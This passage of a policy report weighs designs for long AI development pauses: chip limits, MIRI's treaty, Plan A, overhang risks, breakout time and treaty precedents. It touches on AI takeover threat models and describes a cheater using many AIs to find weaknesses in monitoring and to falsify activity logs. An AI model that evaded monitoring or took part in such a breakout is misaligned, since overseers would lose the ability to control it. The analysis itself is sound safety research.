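| 2 | 10 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 4 years |

At the threefold rate that MIRI's researchers cite, ten years would be too long unless inspectors found nearly every chip. But the pause would probably lower that rate, because researchers find better training methods by running experiments on chips that can train models. The op-ed proposes keeping some of these chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Research there into cheaper training would shorten the pause, so the preserves would need rules about what scientists may study.

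#### Weaknesses of the chip design

AI could keep getting more capable even if all training stopped. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to get frontier-level results from a weaker model using only inference, such as sampling many answers to the same question or giving the model tools and letting it work in many steps. Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through the training of new models, but not that they would prevent all gains in capability. A ten-year pause would probably also need some limit on inference.

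Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because much of it is inference. A cheater could use legal chips to generate a model's attempts at a task, then update the weights on a small hidden stock of other chips. Chips with built-in weights would block this because they couldn't run the updated model, but chips that accept any approved model would need a reliable way to recognize one.

Built-in weights also make mistakes hard to correct. If people found after three years that an approved model had a dangerous flaw, they could not patch it on chips already in use, though they could put filters around the model or replace the hardware. OpenAI's testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, so it would be a risky choice for a chip meant to last ten years.

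Finally, the governments would have to stay patient. Eichengreen and colleagues describe the pause as a repeated game, in which a state that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of the agreement later. If the agreement has no end date, a state that values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's would value those lost benefits at nine times one year's benefit. At 70%, the figure would be only 2.3 times, so a much smaller immediate gain could make cheating worthwhile. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that American and Chinese policymakers may lack this patience.

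Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, though he expects AI-caused disruption could change it within months. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise argues that political will may change dramatically as AI transforms the world. A crisis might well persuade two governments to sign. But the pause would then have to keep political support for years, and if it worked, the public would see fewer crises during that time.

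### Plan A and MIRI's treaty

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI advance much further before stopping it. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan has the United States and China reaching a deal in 2029, a pause starting in 2035, and a restart in 2040. Compute would grow quickly in the early 2030s, and AI would be at the level of human experts when the pause began. The halt would take up only five of the 11 years between the deal and the restart.

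The team wants this much time because it thinks alignment is far from solved. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) writes that getting the risk very small requires "many years of slowdown". He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI.

Lifland also wants to start well before 2029. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate a long agreement, either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race, so the early pause could be short.

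Stopping at expert level would give people five years to use AI that was as good as a human expert at medicine, engineering and perhaps alignment research, without taking the last and most dangerous step. But they would have to keep such systems under control throughout, with far more compute in the world than there is today. That compute would also help a cheater and leave other countries less time to react.

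Scher and colleagues at MIRI think humanity could probably survive most of the catastrophes AI might cause, but not one in which AI permanently disempowers people. They consider a halt the only acceptable answer to that risk. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so nobody can say when researchers will solve it. Governments can lift a long limit early if alignment turns out to be easy, but if a short limit expires before researchers have solved it and AI takes over, no government can reverse the result.

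This is a good reason not to choose a short term, though it relies on governments lifting the limit when they should. After 20 years, an agency would have thousands of staff whose jobs depended on the limit, and the companies with approved models would be glad to have no new competitors. The argument also assumes that the world can recover from delay. It can recover at least part of the lost economic growth, but not the people who die of diseases that a later model might have cured.

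The idea of waiting decades is older than both plans. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments first spend 20 years preventing anyone from building superintelligence, but no government adopted the proposal. Plan A's five-year halt is a quarter as long as that first phase.

### How much delay would a limit buy?

In one run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Someone posted this result in a comment. It is not a published finding, and it depends on uncertain assumptions about how much of AI's progress comes from compute.

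In that run, three years of ordinary progress take 12 years, so AI advances at about a quarter of its usual pace. It still advances because researchers keep finding better methods for the chips they have. If the same ratio held for later starts, each year of waiting would shorten the delay by about three years. A freeze from the beginning of 2028 would move automated coding to 2036, and one from 2029 would move it to 2033. The true relationship is unlikely to be this simple, but a freeze can't delay automated coding that has already arrived, and some members of the team expect it as early as 2027.

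Even a long delay makes the world safer only under certain conditions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of living with a given model from the danger of moving to a more capable one. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period adds 0.0282 to the total hazard, because people live with the first model for an extra year. The pause later lowers it by 0.201, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

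The result favors an early pause, but it assumes that going twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous per month. If danger rises more steeply than speed, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit. The hardwired pause would also lose this benefit because it stops the supply of new training chips. Without growth in compute, the same model implies that a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds danger. At the first model's hazard rate, ten such years would add 0.282 to the cumulative hazard, equivalent to about a 25% chance of catastrophe. Plan A would hold a more capable model, and if that model were twice as hazardous, Plan A's five-year halt would add the same amount.

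These hazard rates are assumptions, and the real rates could be far lower. But keeping things as they are wouldn't justify a long limit. Researchers would have to spend the years making existing models safer and learning how to build safer ones, and somebody would have to fund them throughout.

*Agreements Have a Clock* is more optimistic about what researchers can achieve. Assuming that a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months, it estimates that a 24-month pause kept by both countries would leave a 6.7% chance of global catastrophe, and a 36-month pause would leave 2.3%. If takeoff would instead last 36 months, the figures are 26.1% and 10.3%. A country pausing alone would be overtaken after about a year. Even with the best timing, the risk would be 29% with an 18-month takeoff and 49% with a 36-month one.

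The model strongly supports a shared pause over a unilateral one, but it supports a very long pause less strongly. In the faster case, the third year cuts the remaining risk by about two-thirds. If each further year did the same, a five-year pause would leave a risk of about 0.3%, and another five years could remove very little more. Someone who wants ten years or more has to believe that safety research is much harder than this model assumes. MIRI's researchers do believe that, and no experiment so far can settle whether they are right.

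### The people who would die waiting

A little over 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and stop aging, a ten-year delay would lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. IFP lists cures for diseases, faster economic growth and new technologies among the benefits that a slowdown could postpone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400. On these figures, building superintelligence would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97%.

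That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, and in many versions of his model the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His argument can therefore support a short, late pause, but it counts against starting one early or holding it for decades. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by creating an overhang.

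A simplified calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Suppose 0.75% of the people alive today die each year until superintelligence arrives, and it then either kills or saves everyone left. If the chance of disaster is 20% now, a ten-year delay must reduce it to about 14%, and a 20-year delay must reduce it to 7%. After about 30 years, more than a fifth of today's population has died, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would save fewer of them than building it now would on average. At a starting risk of 50%, that point arrives only after about 90 years.

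By the same calculation, if each further year kept reducing the risk by the same proportion, the best length for the pauses in *Agreements Have a Clock* would be about four years with the faster takeoff and six with the slower. Each year beyond that would lead to more deaths than it prevented, but even a ten-year pause would result in fewer deaths than no pause. Plan A's five-year halt would be about right, although the slower progress in the years before it would also do some harm.

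Supporters of a long limit can reply that these calculations depend on an enormous medical benefit arriving almost immediately. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, building it would be worth the risk only if the chance of disaster were below 33%. New treatments also need trials, factories and clinics, so many of the people who died in the first years of a limit would have died without it, especially in poor countries.

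A long limit also wouldn't stop medical progress. All three designs would let people keep using existing models, and under Plan A they would have expert-level AI before the halt. The loss from waiting is the difference between what those models can do for medicine and what superintelligence could do. If expert-level AI could find most of the cures, five more years without superintelligence would do much less harm than Bostrom's comparison implies.

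The deepest disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who already exist. If future generations count too, a takeover could also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later, and even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. Bostrom made that argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. This disagreement can't be settled by measurement. A government that imposed a 20-year limit would in effect ask people who are old or ill now to give up a chance of treatment for the sake of people not yet born.

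### Could AI finish the safety work in a year?

Someone can accept that alignment is hard and still think a short limit would be enough, because AI models might do in one year what would take human researchers ten. Anthropic's models have already beaten two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, and better models should be more useful. On this view, a long early pause wastes time because it stops developers from building the systems that could do the research.

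Critics of a pause add that alignment research needs capable models to study. Before large language models, alignment researchers mostly worked on theory and small experiments. A method that works on today's models could also fail on much more capable ones, which may have a different design. Researchers might then learn less from ten years of careful work on a 2026 model than from one year with its successors.

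How much AI could shorten the work depends on how much of it people still have to do. Suppose a safety program would take humans ten years, and AI can do 80% of it a hundred times as fast. If people must do the other 20% at normal speed, the program takes just over two years. If they must do half, it takes about five. The human share would include checking the AI's results, watching systems in use over long periods, and deciding how much risk to accept. Some of this work can't be sped up by running more models.

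Checking is also the step where trust matters most. If researchers don't know whether a model is aligned, they can't accept its proof that the next model will be aligned without checking it. A model could produce a thousand plausible papers in a week, and people would need to find the one with a hidden flaw. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating safety research nebulous.

One experiment can't show which side is right. Better evidence would come from problems where humans can check the answer independently, for example by planting faults in a model and asking AI systems to find and remove them. If AI did this reliably, and its methods kept working as models became more capable, the case for a ten-year limit would be much weaker. Plan A's halt comes later than the one in MIRI's treaty, so it would allow more of this testing, but people would have to control systems that are more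 dangerous during the tests.

### Who would hold power in the meantime?

A limit of a few months would leave most institutions as they were, but a ten-year limit would give a small group lasting control over a technology that almost everyone uses. If chips ran only approved models, whoever approved the models could decide what kind of AI was available to the whole world. Officials might begin by rejecting models that help people make weapons and later reject ones that criticize the government. The United States and China would have the most influence, and other countries would depend on their decisions.

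Developers of existing frontier models would gain power too, and Eichengreen and colleagues warn that they could become privileged monopolists. A developer that raises its prices now risks losing customers to a better model, but no newcomer could train one under a hardwired pause. Eichengreen and colleagues want regulation to prevent developers from exploiting their position, which could mean price controls or a duty to license approved models to other companies. Regulators would then supervise prices as well as safety, and would have more reason to stay on good terms with the companies they supervise.

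The usual reply is that a race would concentrate power even more, because the first company or government to control a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, with no treaty to restrain it. An agreement at least divides control between two rivals, each of which would object if the other misused it. But rivals can agree on things that suit them both, and neither government would have much reason to object if the other used the approval rules to silence its own critics.

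A treaty could reduce this danger by keeping the test for approval narrow, requiring the approving body to publish its reasons for each decision, and giving other countries seats on that body. More seats would make abuse harder, but a dangerous model would also be harder to withdraw quickly because more governments would have to agree.

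## What happens when a limit ends, lapses or is broken?

A limit can end as planned, lapse because nobody renews it, or collapse because a party cheats or leaves. In every case, developers can then use whatever they accumulated while it held. If they accumulated a lot, AI could advance faster after the limit than it would have without one.

The only limits that have ended so far are company pauses, which lasted a few weeks at most, too little time for much to accumulate. None of the treaties, remedies and withdrawal rules discussed here has been put into practice.

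### What builds up during a limit

An overhang can consist of chips, methods or data, and chips are the easiest to count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A company that kept growing at that rate during a one-year ban on training would have about four times as much compute for its first run afterward.

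Better training methods accumulate during a ban on large training runs because people can still have ideas and test them in small experiments. If these methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, applying five years of unused progress would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 243. The real figure would probably be lower, since researchers need large runs to learn which methods work at scale.

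Data can accumulate too, if the limit allows inference. Models could attempt millions of programming and mathematics problems while software checked their answers, and a developer could train on the correct answers as soon as the limit ended. This kind of overhang is the hardest to remove, because inspectors can seal chips but can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the data.

According to a comment on the website of AI Impacts, a research group, some people use "overhang" for a related problem. Training a model takes so much compute that whoever finishes can immediately run a huge number of copies. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for every token. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could run about 400,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights, with each copy writing 50 tokens a second. The more chips there are when a limit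 ends, the more copies of the next model could start work immediately.

### Davidson's objection to Plan A

From about 2030, Plan A would deliberately create a large overhang by holding back new methods while data centers kept growing. The AI Futures Project thinks it is safer to improve AI with more chips than with unfamiliar designs. Tom Davidson objected to this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* in July 2026. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then puts up huge buildings made of dry tinder to study and guide the fire, so that it will spread much faster if it gets in later.

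On Davidson's reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise makes a takeoff driven by better software about five times faster. The takeoff would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. If the deal collapsed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

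He adds that the number of companies and countries able to attempt such a takeoff would also grow during the 2030s. Each would have reason to fear that another might go first, which would give it a reason to go first itself. Anyone who broke the treaty could also use all the methods that companies had published but the treaty's members had judged too dangerous to apply.

The factor of five is an estimate of something nobody has observed. The table shows how long a one-year takeoff would last under other assumptions.

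| Speedup from each tenfold rise in compute | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute | 10,000 times, if a tenth of the work can't be sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days | 57 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days | 41 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours | 37 days |

The last column reflects an objection from a reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they own. Compressing a year of work into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such delay at the first attempt. If even a tenth of the work has a fixed duration, the takeoff takes at least about five weeks. That is still alarmingly fast, but it would give governments time to meet.

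Another reader thinks the main constraint is that today's models learn deep new skills only through slow retraining. If so, extra chips might not start a takeoff by themselves. But if an AI or a human researcher found a faster way for models to learn, the chips would already be available to use with it, so this reader considers the chips a bigger danger than the models.

Davidson's conclusion does not hold if the limit also stops the growth of chips, as the hardwired pause would. It is also much weaker for short limits. The AI Futures Project's rule implies that, after a one-year ban in which compute grows fourfold, a takeoff that would otherwise have taken a year would take about four and a half months.

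The objection also matters less to someone who already expects disaster. Davidson concedes that if the chance of extinction is 99% without Plan A, a faster takeoff can hardly make it worse. But if the chance is 10% because a shortage of compute would prevent a rapid takeoff, Plan A could create a new danger.

Whether to accept Plan A depends on both the chance that it collapses and the risk without a deal. As a rough example, suppose the risk is 5% if the deal holds until researchers solve alignment, and 90% if it collapses. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 75% should accept Plan A unless the chance of collapse is above 82%, while someone who puts it at 10% should refuse if that chance is above 6%.

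### Have other technologies rebounded after a pause?

In December 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for past cases of overhang. It looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back toward the trend, made possible by inputs that had kept improving.

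The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, but engines kept improving and engineers developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. Speeds didn't quite return to the old trend, and then progress stopped again.

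Optical cables fit the overhang pattern on a graph, but their pause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes to work at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. A follow-up in the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered navies between the world wars and found at most one similar case, the US Navy.

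AI Impacts suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave a field that might be banned again, and a banned industry buys less of its main input, so that input improves more slowly. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on training might shrink the overhang by reducing demand for chips.

This is useful evidence against assuming that every pause leads to a jump. But governments have completely lifted bans on few technologies, so there were few chances to see a rebound. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that the bottleneck in many fields is research into the technology itself, while in AI it might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

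The finding is least reassuring about Plan A, because the plan would remove most of the causes that AI Impacts lists. Under Plan A, AI companies would earn enormous revenue throughout, investors would keep paying for data centers, and demand for chips would rise. The historical record is a better guide to a ban that made AI a poor investment.

### Breakout time

Whether a broken limit leads to disaster depends on how quickly the other parties can react. Breakout time is how long a party that starts to break a limit would need to reach the capability the limit was supposed to prevent. The term comes from nuclear arms control. Negotiators designed the 2015 Iran deal to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

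An agreement is safe against a given violation only if detection, decision and response together take less time than breakout. Suppose inspectors audit each data center once a month, governments need two weeks to agree on what to do, and cutting off the power takes three days. The total is up to 47 days, which is quick enough if breakout takes a year but much too slow for the two-week takeoff that Davidson fears could happen in 2033. Even with instant detection, governments would need 17 days to agree and cut off the power.

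A higher ceiling shortens breakout time because it leaves less research to do and allows better models, which can help with that research. Suppose four generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous one, and that with AI help they would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop. With the ceiling at today's level, breakout takes 22.5 months. That falls to 10.5 months if the treaty permits the next generation, and to 4.5 months if it also permits the one after that. A ceiling can therefore be too high even when every permitted model is harmless.

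The drafter could compensate by reducing the number of chips. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, restoring the 22.5 months after raising the ceiling by one generation would require cutting available compute to about a third. The drafter would also want a wide margin. If an estimate of breakout time could be three times too long, a treaty that needs one year should aim for an estimated three.

Breakout time also shrinks as researchers publish better methods, so a ceiling that was safe at signing may have to come down later. Governments could order a company to delete a model that only the company holds, but they can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

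A secret project would be much slower than one using declared data centers. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a writer who helped with the scenario, the AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a takeoff. This roughly fits the AI Futures Project's own rule about compute, under which a takeoff that would take one year with all the chips would take about 19 years with 1.5% of them.

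The plan's publication requirement would help the secret project, however, because the project could copy everyone else's methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, partly answers this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big data centers could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden cluster should be even more worried about having no treaty. That supports having some agreement, but it doesn't make the hidden cluster less dangerous.

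### Mutually assured compute destruction

The faster way to break Plan A is to misuse declared data centers, which hold nearly all the chips. Under the plan's remedy, called mutually assured compute destruction, each side can destroy the other's new data centers if the deal collapses. This would return the world to roughly the compute it had before the deal.

Kokotajlo would do this in two ways. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build its in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without attacking the other's home territory. Kokotajlo isn't committed to those two countries and expects others would volunteer in return for money or influence. Destroying the chips is supposed to be a last resort, too damaging for a government to use in a tariff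 dispute.

Davidson first objects that detection may take too long. A cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to find weaknesses in the monitoring system, then copy the new model and methods elsewhere just before the data centers were destroyed. Kokotajlo responds that research data centers' activity logs should be published in real time, so that rival companies and governments could check them. Public logs would be much better than a monthly visit, but they wouldn't help if the cheat could falsify them.

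Second, the response might be too slow even after detection. The violator could secretly disable the chips' shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend the site. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from going near its own data centers. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and put some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither could stop Europe alone, and Europe could join one of them against the other.

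His third objection worries him most. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centers after an American violation, because the United States would then destroy China's. China would also end up further behind. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both sides lost their new data centers, it would have only a tenth as much. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

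Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, but considers this an advantage because it prevents casual use. He thinks a government would act anyway if it believed its rival was about to take over the world or lose control of a superintelligence. If it didn't act, that would probably be because researchers had made real progress and the danger looked small, an outcome that would still be better than the present race.

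This reply works only if governments judge the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. The threat to destroy data centers would also weaken as AI's share of the economy grew. Suppose a government regards an AI takeover as losing everything and thinks that destroying the data centers would prevent it. If destroying them would cost 5% of its economy, it should act once it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 5%, but if it would cost half the economy, it should wait until the chance is above 50%. Breakout time would shrink over the same years, so governments would need stronger evidence and have less time to collect it.

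Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies, and people would have to trust AI with the decision before they had solved alignment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for covering surveillance and mutual destruction in detail but including almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions. Making those decisions is the hardest part of the response to speed up.

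### Limiting chips instead of methods

Davidson tentatively prefers banning new chip factories and data centers while letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If an agreement to do this collapsed, companies would have better methods but would still need years to build more data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. Unlike a limit on methods, a chip limit therefore continues to slow developers for some time after it ends.

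Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with this version but prefers his own for several reasons. Governments can destroy a data center but not the knowledge of a method. He suspects that new designs cause more of the risk than larger versions of familiar ones. Spare compute could also be used to run safer but less efficient AI, such as models that reason in readable text instead of internal numbers that people can't interpret. If the safer design needed ten times the compute, a world that kept building chips might have enough within a year or two.

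Methods also leak, so a secret project would gain more if the world relied on better software. Forethought proposes strengthening security and favoring methods that work only on very large clusters, because a project with a few hidden chips couldn't use those methods.

Davidson's best argument is that limiting chips is easier to reverse than building them. The world could build more chips later if new methods prove hard to control, but changing course after building them would mean destroying data centers and factories worth trillions of dollars. This is a good reason to limit chips while nobody knows whether mutual destruction would work. It's less persuasive if a dangerous method could appear early and run on the chips that already exist.

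Limiting chips would also preserve more of the American lead than Plan A would. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up on compute and could read every published method, so it would be in a much stronger position if the race restarted. Davidson considers this a serious drawback but thinks Plan A would still reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

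### Ending a limit in steps

Most of this danger comes from releasing the whole overhang at once. Under stepped release, a regulator lets developers use it gradually. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips before a one-year ban and 400,000 after it. The regulator could allow frontier training on 100,000 chips in the first quarter and raise the limit by 25% each quarter. The company could use all 400,000 chips 21 months after the ban ended, and outsiders could test the models from each stage before the next one began.

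Under Plan A, the United States and China would similarly raise a ceiling on AI capability in the early 2030s, at the same time and by the same amount, until it reached the level of top human experts. The AI Futures Project's domestic plan would also proceed in steps, with an initial pause followed by an adjustable compute allowance.

Methods need their own schedule, because a company held to its old number of chips could still make a large jump by adopting five years of unused ideas in one run. A regulator could approve a few methods at a time and require tests after each. It could also require companies to delete stored data or declare it before training, but it would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers to enforce this.

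A legal weakness of stepped release is that the regulator needs power over training after the ban ends. If the whole law expired with the ban, there would be no steps, so the drafter would have to give the release rules a later expiry date. Companies would also lobby hardest during the release, when they owned expensive chips they could not use.

Steps also don't help if someone breaks the limit, since a cheat can ignore the schedule. But they reduce the temptation to cheat, because a developer that expects more chips next quarter gains less by breaking the limit now. *Introducing Plan A* adds a reason not to make the steps too slow. As chips and methods improve, AI that now needs a data center the size of a small city might eventually need only the kind of computer a university owns. Anyone could then hide the necessary hardware, and inspections would no longer guarantee much.

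### Can a great power leave?

The proposals differ most in what they require of a party that wants to stop.

| Limit | Status | Planned end | If a party leaves or breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | In force, voluntary | January at the earliest, if Amodei is satisfied with progress | The company can drop it at any time |
| Aguirre's American pause above 10^27 FLOP | On paper | Gives way to binding international caps | The United States may lift it if other countries refuse similar steps |
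| Plan A | On paper | Both states raise the ceiling together | Each side can destroy the other's new data centers |
| MIRI's draft treaty | On paper | None fixed | A state gives 12 months' notice, surrenders its chips and remains subject to enforcement |

Aguirre's rule is the easiest to carry out, because the United States needs nobody's permission to lift its own pause. The rule protects the country from pausing alone, but any overhang its companies have built up remains. MIRI's rule is meant to prevent the overhang from being used at all.

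Under the MIRI draft, a state may withdraw with a year's notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, it must help the treaty's agency certify that it won't be able to train or use dangerous AI after leaving. In practice, it would have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, under the agency's supervision. After it left, the other members could still take "protective actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

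This rule closes the loophole North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons. The members could probably enforce it against a country that imports its chips and depends on foreign trade by cutting off both. That country would then be unlikely to build a frontier model alone.

The United States or China might leave because it believed the other was cheating and that it needed powerful AI to defend itself. The treaty would then require it to give up the chips it wanted to use. That government would probably expel the inspectors, and might not give notice until it had finished preparing.

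The treaty's low ceiling wouldn't guarantee much time either. If GPT-6 Astra took 100,000 chips four to six months to train, a state with a million similar chips could do a run of that size in 12 to 18 days. Inspectors could lengthen that time by keeping some chips switched off and dividing the rest into small groups joined by slow links, because the state would first have to restore power and rewire its data centers.

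If a state left the agreement, the other members could stop selling it chips and equipment, but the chips it already had would work for years. They could resume their own AI development, which might deter a state from leaving but would also end the limit. They could also corrupt training runs in its data centers or bomb the buildings. Any visible attack on a country with nuclear weapons would risk a war, and its government would know how reluctant the others were to start one.

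The certification duty is therefore unlikely to disarm a great power that refuses to comply. It could still give early warning, since expelling inspectors during the notice period would be much easier to detect than a secret training run. To make the duty enforceable, the members would need some control over the chips before anyone wanted to leave, for example by placing them in third countries or requiring codes from a rival, as Plan A does. A great power might refuse to sign a treaty on those terms, and even if it signed, the other members would have to be willing to use that control.

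## What do earlier time-limited bans and treaties show?

No country has signed a treaty on AI training, so the evidence about long limits comes from agreements and pauses covering nuclear weapons, biology and the ozone layer. Seven cases are most relevant to how to set a term, review it and end it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals are still in force and have no end date. Of the other five, an American-Russian arms treaty expired in February 2026, the Iran nuclear deal broke down, a moratorium on nuclear tests ended with about two days' warning, and two pauses in biology were replaced by safety rules.

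### The NPT's 25-year first term

The NPT took effect in March 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, commits them to pursue disarmament, and bars every other member from acquiring any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the other members' nuclear sites to check that no material goes into weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union, the main drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany did not. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) explain in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* that both were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever while the countries that had them made no promise to disarm, and that both worried NATO might dissolve. Switzerland objected that nuclear science was moving too fast for a permanent commitment. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically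 for every government that had not given six months' notice.

The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty settled on a term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would choose whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Graham points out in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that with a simple expiry date, governments would have had to repeat the original negotiation, and any that expected the treaty to end on a known date would have felt pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons the day after. A developer that buys chips during a one-year ban on training, to be ready when it ends, is responding to the same incentive.

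But the compromise didn't specify what would happen if the members failed to decide. In 1988 India, which had never joined the treaty, and Nigeria, a member, told the United Nations that it would expire in 1995. Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that it would continue. His reading of the negotiations is persuasive, though he worked for a government that badly wanted the treaty to last. If the members had deadlocked, they would have had to argue about whether the treaty still existed.

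On 11 May 1995, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In the same package, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But they gave up their best source of leverage, since the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes to keep the treaty in force.

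#### Reviews that nobody can agree on

NPT members review the treaty every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, an issue unresolved since the 1995 package. In 2022 Russia objected to language about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

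The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks, the third in a row to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut his draft from 13 pages to eight to seek consensus. One of the main obstacles was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused to accept it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

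The cuts had already removed much of what the non-nuclear states wanted. The deleted text included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not let the nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The president also sought a separate decision on improving the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

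The next conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will have passed between agreed outcomes. The treaty still binds all 191 members because its survival no longer depends on a successful review. If the members had instead chosen five-year extensions that needed everyone's consent, the treaty could have lapsed as early as 2005, when the review conference also ended without agreement. The drawback is that reviews can fail repeatedly without any consequence for the nuclear powers.

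#### How North Korea left

A member may leave the NPT if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. MIRI's draft treaty has the same grounds for leaving, but the NPT requires only three months' notice. Under the NPT, the events must be related to the treaty's subject, and the member must explain them in its notice to the other members and the UN Security Council.

In 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors had concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and had asked to visit two more sites. North Korea complained of a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the inspectors of bias. After talks, it suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it had to wait only the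 one remaining day. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

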